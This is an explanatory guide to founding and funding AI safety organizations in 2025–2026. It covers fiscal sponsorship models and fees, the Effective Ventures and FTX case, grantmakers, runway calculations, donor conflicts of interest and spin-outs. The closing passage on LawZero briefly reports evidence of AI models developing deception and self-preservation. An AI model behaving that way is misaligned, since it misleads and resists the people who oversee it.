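In the United States, founders first incorporate a nonprofit under state law, which is fairly quick. They then ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to recognize it under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which exempts charities from most income tax and lets their donors deduct gifts. One commenter on *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a guide for founders in the effective altruism movement, recommends a short form for groups that expect $50,000 or less in revenue. Approval can still take a few months, but it is backdated to the group's formation if the group applied within 27 months of forming.

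Most safety research organizations are too big for the short form and have to file the full application, which requires much more detail about their plans and finances. Apollo Research's first large grant, for example, was about 30 times the short form's limit. The IRS fee is only a few hundred dollars. Legal advice usually costs more, and the application usually takes a lot of the founders' time.

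The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, charges nothing for registration, but the process can be slow. Effective Ventures, which later sponsored many other projects, became a company in February 2012 and a registered charity in November, according to the Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). Some of those nine months may have passed before it applied. A British charity also needs trustees and can rarely pay them.

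### How fiscal sponsorship works

A fiscal sponsor lets a group start before it has done any of this. In Model A, the most common arrangement for safety projects, the project becomes part of the sponsor and has no separate legal existence.

The sponsor checks that the work fits its own charitable purpose and agrees on terms with the project lead. Founders should read the intellectual property clause closely. Superbloom, for example, owns anything a Model A project creates, which could include a safety group's code and datasets, unless a written agreement says otherwise (Superbloom, 2026).

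Donors pay the sponsor, which owns the money and has the final say over its use, a right accountants call "variance power". Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor’s Report* (2025) shows $6.6 million reserved for eight sponsored projects at the end of 2024, including $1.9 million for Apollo. Donors had earmarked this money, so Rethink Priorities could not simply spend it on its own research.

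The sponsor also employs the staff. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, even the project lead becomes an Ashgro employee. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* reports that its team has brought 114 people onto projects and obtained 32 work visas for them. A work visa usually depends on the employer, so staff who hold one may need a new one if their project leaves the sponsor.

**Payments.** The project lead decides what to buy and the sponsor pays, but the sponsor can refuse a payment that breaks charity law, a donor's conditions or its own policies. Ashgro cannot support candidates for office and can do only a limited amount to influence legislation, which matters to policy groups. Sponsors may also restrict hiring, travel and events. A lawsuit over one project can hurt all the others, so sponsors have good reason to be cautious.

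A sponsor can turn down income as well. After FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures began checking the background of anyone likely to give it or its projects more than $50,000. It also keeps a list of people whose money it will not accept.

Rethink Priorities says that founders of its sponsored projects keep their autonomy and decision-making authority. That autonomy is compatible with the sponsor's variance power as long as the two sides agree, since a sponsor rarely has a reason to interfere with experiments. But if they disagree about a payment, the project lead cannot overrule the sponsor, which legally owns the money. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) notes that some sponsors supervise projects more closely than others, so founders should ask a sponsor's current projects what it has refused.

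Under Model C, the project is a separate legal entity, often a new nonprofit waiting for charitable status. The sponsor accepts donations for the project and passes them on as grants. The sponsor must check that the project spends them on charitable work.

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status of the project | Part of the sponsor | Separate body |
| Who owns donations | Sponsor | Sponsor, until it makes a grant to the project |
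| Who employs the staff | Sponsor | Project |
| Who bears the project's liabilities | Sponsor | Mainly the project |
| Who owns the research | Depends on the agreement, often the sponsor | Usually the project |
| What leaving involves | Moving staff, money and contracts | Asking donors to pay the project directly |

Model C gives founders more control and an easier exit, but they have to run their own payroll and accounts from the start. Model A is usually better for two or three researchers who have never employed anyone.

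### What the fee buys

The table compares three sponsors that take safety projects. The Convergence terms come from *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*.

| Sponsor | Usual fee | Cost on a $500,000 budget | Main services | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 5–10% of revenue | $25,000–50,000 | Accounting, expenses, tax and legal compliance, human resources | AI safety projects that are small or possibly temporary |
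| Convergence | About 7% of spending | About $35,000 | Holding grants, payroll, filings, bookkeeping | Must spend at least $100,000 a year |
| Rethink Priorities | From 14% for new projects | From $70,000 | Similar services, plus recruitment, visas and events | Few places |

Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest by the end of 2025 and supported 15 projects. Its fee is above the 6–10% that *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a guide by one of its own staff, describes as common. The extra services may explain the difference. They could easily save the extra $20,000 or more in fees for a team that needs to hire six people and get visas for three of them, but probably not for a team of three that already works together.

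Several other sponsors serve particular groups. *Founder Toolkit* lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which mainly helps research groups at universities, and Beacon, which handles administration for researchers working on catastrophic risks. SparkWell sponsors projects temporarily while they prepare to become independent. Manifund, the public funding website, can also pass on individual grants. Epoch received $200,000 through Manifund in January 2025 to pilot a new benchmark.

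Suppose a group with $500,000 a year runs its own administration instead of paying a sponsor's fee. It employs an operations manager quarter-time for $30,000, based on a full-time cost of $120,000, and pays $25,000 for accounting, payroll, insurance and legal advice. The total is $55,000, slightly more than Ashgro's highest usual fee and less than Rethink Priorities' lowest usual fee.

These costs are illustrative, but the $25,000 seems reasonable. In 2024, Rethink Priorities spent about $580,000, or 3% of its expenses, on similar outside services. A small organization would spend a larger share of its budget on them because insurance policies and tax returns have a minimum cost, even for an organization with few staff.

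If the group has to wait three months for its own charitable status before it can start, it loses $125,000 worth of research, far more than the sponsor's fee. Sponsorship is therefore usually the better choice in the first year.

Fiscal sponsorship can become more expensive than independence as a group grows. With a budget of $2 million, an independent group might need a full-time operations manager and $40,000 of outside services, for a total of $160,000. A sponsor's 10% fee would be $200,000 and a 14% fee $280,000, although larger projects can often negotiate a lower rate. An independent group can also hire a firm such as Impact Ops, which handles operations for organizations with their own legal entity.

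Sponsorship also leaves plenty of management to the founders. Convergence, for example, expects projects to raise their own money and to recruit and manage their own teams.

### When a sponsor gets into trouble

Effective Ventures shows what can go wrong with fiscal sponsorship. By November 2022, its two charities, one British and one American, sponsored around a dozen projects, including BlueDot Impact and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The combined budget was over $100 million. Zach Robinson, the American charity's former chief executive, says in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that governance had not kept up with this growth. In mid-2022, the two charities had one in-house lawyer between them, and neither had a chief executive.

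Some projects had also spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. In effect, they were spending Effective Ventures' general funds, which nobody had allocated to them. There was no clear procedure for a project that ran out of money.

When FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, all the projects were exposed because they belonged to the same two charities. The Charity Commission opened an inquiry into the British charity in December. Two of that charity's trustees had roles at FTX's philanthropic bodies, one as chief executive of the FTX Foundation. For several weeks, staff on every project needed central approval to comment publicly on FTX. Robinson explains that if one project spoke out, all of them would bear the legal risk. He later thought the policy was too strict and had damaged trust, though he was unsure whether adopting it was a mistake.

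Effective Ventures eventually paid the FTX estate $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, the settlement money came either from FTX or from donors who knew what it was for, so the projects did not have to use other donations to pay it. But an independent investigation and related legal work cost more than $750,000, and staff spent much of their time on the crisis. The investigators found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud.

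The Charity Commission concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently after the collapse. It also found that the charity had neglected its financial policies as its income grew, and had only recently started requiring new trustees to declare conflicts of interest. These findings are useful independent confirmation of Robinson's account, since he had helped run the organization he described.

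Independence would not have protected a project that had taken FTX money itself, because the estate could have sued it directly, and a small charity would have had fewer lawyers. The shared structure mainly harmed projects that had little to do with FTX but still faced the legal risk and the restrictions on speech.

The boards decided in 2023 to make all the projects independent, partly because most of the projects wanted to leave. Robinson expected this to take up to two years. According to Protos' *FTX-linked Effective Ventures sells UK manor at $14.5M loss*, the charity later expected to wind down in "2026 or beyond". Open Philanthropy gave the British charity $460,000 toward the cost of the Centre for Effective Altruism's departure, and made another grant to the American charity for the same purpose.

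Sponsors can also stop sponsoring projects for less dramatic reasons. Rethink Charity decided to close its sponsorship programme in 2022 because it thought other sponsors were at least as good.

Founders can check some of these risks in a sponsor's accounts. Rethink Priorities had $4.7 million in unrestricted net assets at the end of 2024, up from $1 million a year earlier and enough to cover almost three months of its total spending. But about $17.7 million of its cash was above the federal deposit insurance limit, so a bank failure could have affected its projects too. It makes sense to ask any sponsor how it spreads its deposits and what happens when another project overspends.

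### How Epoch AI left its sponsor

A Model A project that wants to leave its sponsor has to replace everything the sponsor provided. It sets up a legal entity, obtains charitable status, recruits a board, opens bank and payroll accounts, and signs new employment contracts with its staff. The sponsor then transfers the remaining money, usually as a grant to the new charity, along with any intellectual property and contracts it holds for the project. Because the sponsor has to agree to much of this, a project should negotiate exit terms before it joins.

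Epoch started in April 2022 with Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said the sponsor had saved Epoch hundreds of hours of operations work and that Epoch could not have managed its recent hiring rounds without this help. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $1.96 million in June 2022, $6.9 million in April 2023 and $4.1 million in April 2024.

At the end of 2024, Rethink Priorities still held $1.4 million for Epoch. In early 2025, Epoch became an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit with its own board, according to Epoch AI (2026). By January 2026, the board had four members, including Sevilla and Ajeya Cotra, who had made grants at Open Philanthropy, Epoch's largest funder. Such overlaps between funders and boards are common in a small field. Epoch publishes its funders, clients and conflicts of interest, so outsiders can judge them.

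Epoch's main funder continued to support it after it became independent. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $8.5 million in April 2025 and, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, another $22.7 million in October 2026.

The timing made financial sense. Epoch spent $5 million in 2025 and had 21 full-time staff. A 14% fee on that spending would have been $700,000, and even a 5% fee $250,000, enough for two operations managers in the earlier example. Epoch may have paid a different rate, but an organization of this size can afford its own administrators. It also had a record of almost three years that donors could judge without relying on the sponsor's reputation.

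### Nonprofit, company or public benefit corporation

Founders who start under a sponsor eventually have to decide who should control the organization and who is likely to pay for it.

| | Nonprofit | Ordinary company | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources of money | Donations, grants, paid work | Investors, customers | Investors, customers |
| Who usually chooses the board | The existing board | Shareholders | Shareholders |
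| What directors must consider | The charitable purpose | Shareholders' interests | Shareholders' interests and the public purpose |
| How hard it is to change | Hard, because charitable assets must stay in charitable use | Fairly easy to add a public purpose if shareholders agree | Fairly easy to drop the public purpose if shareholders agree |

A **nonprofit** suits research with no paying customers, but it can also earn money, so a group that expects some customers doesn't need to become a company. Epoch AI has done paid work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and the British government, and says it puts any profit back into its mission. Before taking on a client, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it will find it harder to raise large sums quickly.

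An ordinary company makes more sense when customers will pay for the product and the founders need investment to build it. TamperSec, the hardware startup from Catalyze's pilot, chose this form. Foundations can sometimes fund a company's charitable work, but they have to do extra checks, and many prefer not to. Investors may also want the company to move towards more profitable research.

Directors of a **public benefit corporation** can turn down some profit to protect its public purpose, which helps when a safety test would delay a sale. The protection is limited because shareholders still choose the directors. Anthropic is one. Apollo also planned to become one, but its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, still held money for it at the end of 2024. Apollo has since left that sponsor.

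Turning a nonprofit into a company is the hardest change. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019. It turned that arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the nonprofit kept a large share of the company. A small research group would have much less at stake, but its founders can't take charitable assets for themselves either.

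If researchers build valuable software with grants to their sponsor, the sponsor may own it and can't simply give it to a company they start later. Founders who expect to sell a product should agree in writing with the sponsor, before they accept the first grant, on who will own the software and on what terms the company could use it.

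## Where the first money comes from

Once a team has a legal home, it can start raising money. Large foundations, smaller donors, governments and investors fund new safety organizations, on very different terms. When a team has little cash, the time a funder takes to decide can matter as much as the amount.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). By September 2026, it was on track to give away $2 billion that year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

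Founders can apply to Coefficient Giving through its calls for proposals. One, *Request for Proposals*, invited AI governance projects from individuals and organizations anywhere in the world, and closed in January 2026. Another, for "capacity building", has no closing date. It covers work that helps the field grow, such as career advice or shared offices, so it would suit a training programme better than a research laboratory. UC Santa Cruz's *Capacity building to address risks from transformative AI* puts the average grant at around $300,000, often spread over several years.

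Coefficient Giving also looks for founders itself. Its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that Coefficient receives no promising applications for most of the work it would like to fund, so its staff sometimes plan a project, search for a suitable founder and persuade that person to take the money. The founder can reshape the plan. The projects it wants founders for include software to stop thieves from copying AI models and ways to check whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty. This approach takes much more staff time than reviewing applications, but the founder knows from the start that a funder wants the project.

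### Smaller funds and individual donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grants, mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It has a fast process and a slow one.

The fast process produces "speculation grants". Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses trusted people, called speculators, who can each approve grants from their own budget. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, a speculator's budget grows if the slow process later values their grants highly. This rewards people for spotting good organizations early. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says most applicants hear back within a month. Charities usually receive the money about 20 working days after approval, though extra checks can add one to three months.

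A speculation grant also guarantees a place in the slower annual round, in which a panel of recommenders compares all the applicants over six to eight months. In 2026, six recommenders had $10–20 million to allocate in the main part of the round. The whole round, which also covered climate change and animal welfare, had $20–40 million. The panel changes every year, so a rejected applicant can try again with different recommenders.

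Nonprofits need charitable status or a fiscal sponsor to apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and companies must already have a bank account. The fund also requires grantees to release their work openly by default, with exceptions where openness would defeat the work's purpose, as with hardware that reveals tampering.

Manifund's regrantors can move faster because one person can approve a grant. In 2025, 13 of them gave away $2 million, or about $154,000 each. Regrantors provided the first $143,000 for Timaeus in August 2023. Later that year, they gave Apollo Research $335,000, after it had raised about $2 million elsewhere.

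Manifund argues that the Timaeus grant alone justified its regranting programme. Timaeus later merged with a group called Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund calculates that if its own grant had bought shares, they would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regrantors had given out in total. This is decent evidence that regrantors can find promising teams before large funders do. But the calculation is based on how much another funder was willing to give, and nobody yet knows how much the research will reduce risk.

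Some of the other routes are smaller or less predictable:

- **The Long-Term Future Fund** pools donations and leaves the decisions to its managers. In 2023, one of them did not expect to prioritize most new organizations.
- **The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF)**, run by Jueyan Zhang, is one of two funders that Manifund recommends for speed. The other is BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants.
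- **Leo Gao's microgrants** are worth $10,000 each. Gao wants unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support.
- **Catalyze Impact's seed funding circle** provides around $50,000–300,000, mostly to nonprofits from its own incubator. Catalyze Impact planned about two rounds a year when it described these terms in early 2025.

Many funds that support AI safety rarely pay for new organizations. For example, Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants of between $63,000 and $500,000, all to existing groups.

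### Government grants

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The total has since reached £27 million. One backer is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research and runs its own programmes.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a two-stage selection process. Staff reduced more than 800 applications to 101, then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60 of them. The average grant would be £450,000 if those projects received the whole £27 million, but some of the money may be for later rounds.

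About 7% of applicants succeeded. The three projects the institute highlighted came from professors at well-known universities and from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. A new group without a track record may find it hard to compete with such applicants. It might do better to join a university's application as a partner or to seek a smaller grant first.

### Investors

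Companies can raise money from ordinary venture capital firms or from investors particularly interested in AI safety. Halcyon Futures makes both grants and investments, while Juniper Ventures, Lionheart Ventures, Mythos Ventures and the Safe AI Fund invest in companies. Catalyze has a separate network for investors who can put in at least $20,000 a year. Most investors negotiate terms with each company.

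Early investors often use a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) with a valuation cap, which is the highest company value at which their money turns into shares. Suppose an investor puts in $500,000 with a cap of $10 million, and new investors later value the company at $20 million. The first investor's money converts at $10 million, so it buys about 5% of the company instead of 2.5%. The new investors' shares then reduce this percentage. The founders do not have to repay the money if the company fails.

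The table compares the main routes.

| Source | Who decides | Typical sum | Time to a decision | What the funder asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its staff | About $300,000 for capacity building, often far more for research organizations | Varies | Work on the agreed project |
| SFF speculation grant | Individual speculators | Varies | Usually up to a month | Open release of the work by default |
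| SFF annual round | A panel, on behalf of Tallinn | Varies | 6–8 months | Open release of the work by default |
| Manifund regrantors | One regrantor, or several together | From a few thousand dollars to about $300,000 | Sometimes days | Work on the agreed project |
| Catalyze's circle | Donors, or regrantors they choose | $50,000–300,000 | About two rounds a year | Usually a place in its incubator first |
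| UK Alignment Project | Expert reviewers and a board | At most £450,000 on average | Two-stage application | An alignment research project |
| Investors | Partners at a firm, or individuals | Varies | Varies | Shares, now or later |

### When to apply for the next grant

To find the last safe date for an application, a team takes its runway and subtracts the months a funder needs to decide and pay:

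latest month to apply = (cash ÷ monthly spending) − months until new money arrives

A team with $600,000 that spends $50,000 a month has 12 months of runway. If the next funder takes seven months, the team has to apply by the end of month five. That leaves no time to recover from a rejection. To leave time for a second funder that takes two months, the team has to apply to the first by the end of month three.

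Hiring means a team must apply for more funding much sooner. If the same team immediately hires two people who each cost $15,000 a month, its spending rises to $80,000 a month and its runway falls to seven and a half months. It then has two weeks to apply to the funder that takes seven months. Founders should therefore redo this calculation before making a job offer.

### Hobbhahn's starter grant

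In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn proposed a standard starter grant of $250,000–500,000 for five people for six months, or about $8,300–16,700 per person per month. Apollo itself estimated that a researcher cost $12,500–20,800 a month, so the low end of the grant would have required modest salaries or cheap computing.

Suppose a team receives $375,000, the middle of the range, and spends $62,500 a month. The table shows when it would need to apply for more.

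| Next source of money | Months until it arrives | Latest time to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Fast regrantor | 1 (assumed) | End of month 5 |
| SFF speculation grant | 2 | End of month 4 |
| SFF speculation grant with extra checks | 3–5 | End of month 1 to end of month 3 |
| SFF annual round | More than 6 | Before the grant starts |

The team would have at most four or five months to produce something worth showing, and it could not rely on SFF's annual round. A better plan would fund six months of research plus two months of waiting. At the same rate of spending, this would cost $500,000, the top of Hobbhahn's range.

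None of the routes above offers this as a standard package. Catalyze's circle comes closest in size, but it mostly serves graduates of one incubator and can fund only a few teams per round. Surplus offers $100,000, but only to software startups. Regrantors can make such a grant if they like a team, and several together gave Timaeus $143,000. At the rate in the example, that would pay Hobbhahn's five people for about two months, and Coordinal Research's $125,000 would pay them for exactly two.

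Funders are probably kept from offering more of these grants by a shortage of people who can judge applications, rather than a shortage of money. Twenty grants of $500,000 would cost $10 million, which is 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving expected to give away in 2026. Coefficient's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that most of this money depends on a tiny number of advisers who can find and check projects. Coefficient was trying to recruit grantmakers when it published this, so it had a reason to stress the shortage.

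A standard grant would save advisers some time because they would not have to negotiate each budget. It would also set a date by which the team must show results or stop. The main objection is that, in Ajeya Cotra's experience, seed grants often led to complications, which take up a grantmaker's time after the money has gone out. A funder could run a small test by making ten such grants and recording how many hours each one took.

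### Depending on one funder

Coefficient's $160 million grant to the merged Timaeus group was at least four times SFF's entire 2026 round and 80 times what Manifund's regrantors gave in 2025. An organization that wants to employ 50 people therefore has few alternatives to Coefficient.

Critics worry that this narrows research. Founders know what the largest funder has supported and can improve their chances by proposing something similar, while people with unusual agendas may never apply. Manifund adds that any grantmaker knows a limited number of people and subjects, and will miss good projects outside them. The organizers of a new $1 million grant round, which Manifund supports, still consider the large funds the most effective way to fund AI safety. But they complain that these funds distribute most of the money privately and give the least attention to small grants.

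In *Just Giving*, the political theorist Rob Reich argues more generally that big foundations have public influence without answering to voters or customers. He thinks their best justification is that they can pay for long-term experiments that governments and markets avoid. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* introduces a July 2026 event where Reich and Berger discussed the new AI fortunes.

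Berger gave Smith a justification close to Reich's. He thinks philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack the support of a majority of voters or a market, and he sees AI safety as one that Coefficient backed when it seemed weird. He also expects other funders to grow. According to KSL, he said in July that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Coefficient co-founder Cari Tuna says in Stanford PACS (2026) that over $200 million of the money it directed in 2025 came from donors other than her and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz. That is roughly a fifth of the total.

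This reply is only partly reassuring, because new donors who follow Coefficient's advice add money without adding a second opinion. Suppose each funder wrongly rejects half of all good but unusual proposals. If three funders judge independently, all three will reject one such proposal in eight (0.5³ = 12.5%). If they all follow one adviser with the same error rate, all three will reject half of these proposals.

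Coefficient's search for founders could strengthen its influence, since its staff then choose the problem as well as the person. But Coefficient complains that few people apply to work on the gaps it has identified, which suggests that founders do not simply follow its wishes. The critics are probably right that some unusual agendas fail to get funding, but too little evidence has been published to show how many.

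Founders can reduce the risk by raising part of their budget elsewhere, even if Coefficient would pay for everything. SFF encourages this with matching pledges. For example, if Tallinn promises to match outside donations two to one, up to an agreed limit, a group that raises $100,000 from other donors can receive another $200,000. A group with a second funder also has somebody to turn to if the first changes its priorities.

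### How investors influence research

Investors need the company to become valuable. If an investor pays $500,000 for 5% of a company and hopes to get back ten times the money, the company has to become worth $100 million, or more if issuing new shares dilutes the stake. A few papers that anyone can use for free will not make it worth that much. The company needs customers, and its research has to help it win them.

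Some people in the field think the safety work investors will pay for is mostly security tooling, such as software that monitors AI agents or blocks attacks on them. Businesses already have security budgets, and they can see whether a product stops an attack. Far fewer would pay to learn whether models that don't exist yet might deceive their developers. Catalyze's pitch to investors fits this view, because it stresses a forecast that the market for making AI safe to use will reach $276 billion by 2030.

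Investors do sometimes pay for research. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, raised $50 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic. Apollo raised about $20 million in 2026 for its public benefit corporation, though that figure is an outside guess by Manifund. Both teams are known mainly for research, but they also have skills that AI companies might buy. Their fundraising therefore doesn't show that investors would back a founder whose agenda would take ten years of mathematics.

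Security tooling can also be good safety work. Coefficient wants founders for several security projects, including software to help companies stop attackers from stealing their models. The problem arises when a company moves from a research question that matters for safety to an easier one that sells. Before taking investors' money, founders can list the research they would continue even if it never earned anything, and ask the investors whether they would accept the company continuing it.

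A company can also fund such research separately, through grants. SFF can recommend grants to companies in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia without taking shares, which suits a project whose results should be public. Manifund suggests that nonprofits could become customers too, since they can buy services from companies and invest in them. Safety startups would then have a market, but it would depend on the same donors who fund the nonprofits.

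### The new money from AI companies

Much of the optimism about funding in 2026 is based on expected donations from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. They can give far more once the companies go public and their shares become easy to sell.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI has not yet gone public. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" and that the listing would have to wait until 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that the company would probably be ready by then (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*, 2026).

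Berger told Smith before the delay that the two listings could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That would be an increase of about 6% on the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025. Berger was repeating a calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spend 10% of this each year, the result is $37 billion, which Berger rounded up. Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes estimate of roughly $300 billion over several years.

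These figures cover all causes, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Even 2% of $40 billion would be $800 million a year, enough to employ 4,000 people at $200,000 each. The technical and governance fields together had about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025. A small share could therefore be more than existing organizations can use, which is one reason funders are looking for founders.

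The money will also arrive gradually. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that ordinary employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day. Most other holders have to wait up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, and the co-founders up to a year. The value of the co-founders' pledge also changes with the share price. It was $112 billion at the $83 sale price and about $150 billion when the shares opened at $111.50, and it would be $56 billion if they fell to half the sale price. A founder who needs money this winter should not count on any of it.

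Anthropic will match employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own, and plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. People who have never given away large sums will make many of the other giving decisions. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient would become, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals. Having many separate donors could be better for new organizations than relying on one foundation, provided the donors don't all take the same advice. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings to create the world's largest charities, so a few institutions, probably including the OpenAI Foundation, may still end up with some of the money.

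### Conflicts of interest

Safety organizations test AI companies' models and sometimes call for rules that would cost those companies money. If donors fund these organizations with AI shares, the organizations' work could hurt those donors financially. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what the companies are worth.

Many safety groups could lose funding at the same time if their donors' AI shares fall sharply. This could happen after a serious accident, when the groups' work would be most useful. Donors can limit this risk by selling shares early and investing the proceeds elsewhere, or by funding groups several years in advance.

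The effect on what researchers say is harder to fix. One critical report is unlikely to move Anthropic's share price much, so a donor's financial loss may be small. But a donor who works at Anthropic may like its approach to safety, trust its managers and find some criticisms unfair. Researchers who hope for that donor's money can avoid those subjects without being asked. Selling the shares doesn't remove this problem, because the donor still has the same friends and opinions.

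The established funders also have financial ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in the company. KSL reports that they moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, but the nonprofit may still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Tallinn, whose funding is the main alternative to Coefficient's, has a similar conflict of interest because he also invested early in Anthropic.

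Government programmes can also rely partly on money from AI companies. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers. The institute selects the projects, with outside experts reviewing the proposals, so researchers have more distance from the companies than they would with a direct grant.

Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stakes as the companies. Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds, investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, but this is limited evidence of Coefficient's independence because OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor and had asked Redwood to investigate. Stronger evidence would be a Coefficient grantee publishing findings that seriously embarrass Anthropic and then receiving its next grant as usual.

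New organizations can make it easier for outsiders to judge whether donors influence their findings. They can publish the names of their funders, as Epoch AI does, and state which donors hold large stakes in companies the organization studies. Each grant agreement can also bar the donor from seeing or approving findings before publication. These steps take little effort at the start but become harder once a group has 30 salaries to pay and one donor covers most of them.

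## Spin-outs from existing institutions

In a spin-out, a team separates from the institution where it began (its parent). The parent agrees to the move and normally lets the team take much of its work along. A team applying for its first grant usually has to persuade donors that its members can work together, and a spin-out team has already shown this at its parent.

A spin-out differs from resigning to start something new. Employees who resign don't need their employer's consent, but they have no right to the code, data or grants they leave behind. A spin-out also differs from leaving a fiscal sponsor, as Epoch AI did in early 2025. Epoch already had its own leaders, donors and name, so it mainly had to replace the administrative services its sponsor had provided.

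### METR and the Alignment Research Center

METR is a nonprofit that tests what the most advanced AI agents can do and whether their developers might lose control of them. It grew out of Beth Barnes's evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. METR calls 2023 its first full year of operation, so the project was probably less than two years old when it separated. Emma Abele joined Barnes in March 2023 and helped set up the independent organization, according to METR's *Emma Abele*.

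The evaluations team announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC. On 4 December it took the name METR and said its "incubation period" at ARC was ending. ARC looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, work that a few researchers can pursue for years, while evaluators need engineers, a steady supply of new models and good relations with the companies that build them. One set of managers would have struggled to serve both teams, even with plenty of money.

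METR's team had already built some of its reputation at ARC, where it published an explanation of responsible scaling policies. Under these policies, an AI company commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. METR says many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea.

Less than five months after the separation, Abele became executive director and Barnes moved to head of research. In October 2024, the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

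METR received $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million in one year, according to tax data in Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*. Its net assets at the end of that year equalled the year's $5.4 million surplus, so these were probably its first separate accounts. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It now lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team.

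METR also takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. These restrictions would be harder to impose on a parent organization that had other teams to fund. METR still depends on the companies it assesses because it uses free access to their models.

### Elicit and Ought

Six days after the evaluations team announced its plans, the board of the nonprofit Ought announced that Elicit, Ought's research assistant, had become a separate public benefit corporation. Ought worked on using machine learning to help people reason, and Elicit finds papers and extracts information from them.

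Ought had experimented with asking Elicit's users for donations. As a company, Elicit could sell shares instead, and it raised $9 million in seed funding led by Fifty Years, the firm that runs the 5050 founder programme. By then, more than 200,000 researchers used Elicit each month, so investors could judge an existing product.

Ought sold its intellectual property, including its main product, to the new company, Elicit, and kept a stake in it (Ought, 2023). Most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit too. Ought's board expected the organization to do very little for the next few years, but said it might resume its charitable work if Elicit returned profits to investors.

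The board said that Elicit could raise money and grow faster as a company, and that the shares made the sale financially sensible for Ought. Both are good reasons for a software product, but they don't show whether the change was good for AI safety. Elicit's first job ads after the separation were for product managers and software engineers. Better reasoning tools could help people handle advanced AI, as Ought hoped, but they could also speed up all research, including research that makes AI more capable.

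### LawZero and Mila

Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, a large AI research institute in Montreal, long before he founded LawZero. In March 2025, he announced that he would step down as Mila's scientific director and become its scientific adviser. Mila said the change would give him more time for AI safety research and international policy.

LawZero launched on 3 June 2025 after incubating at Mila. LawZero (2025) said Yoshua Bengio had founded it in response to evidence that leading AI models were developing dangerous behaviours, including deception and self-preservation. He wanted researchers to have a place where safety came before commercial goals. Its main project, Scientist AI, is meant to monitor AI agents and block harmful actions without pursuing goals of its own.

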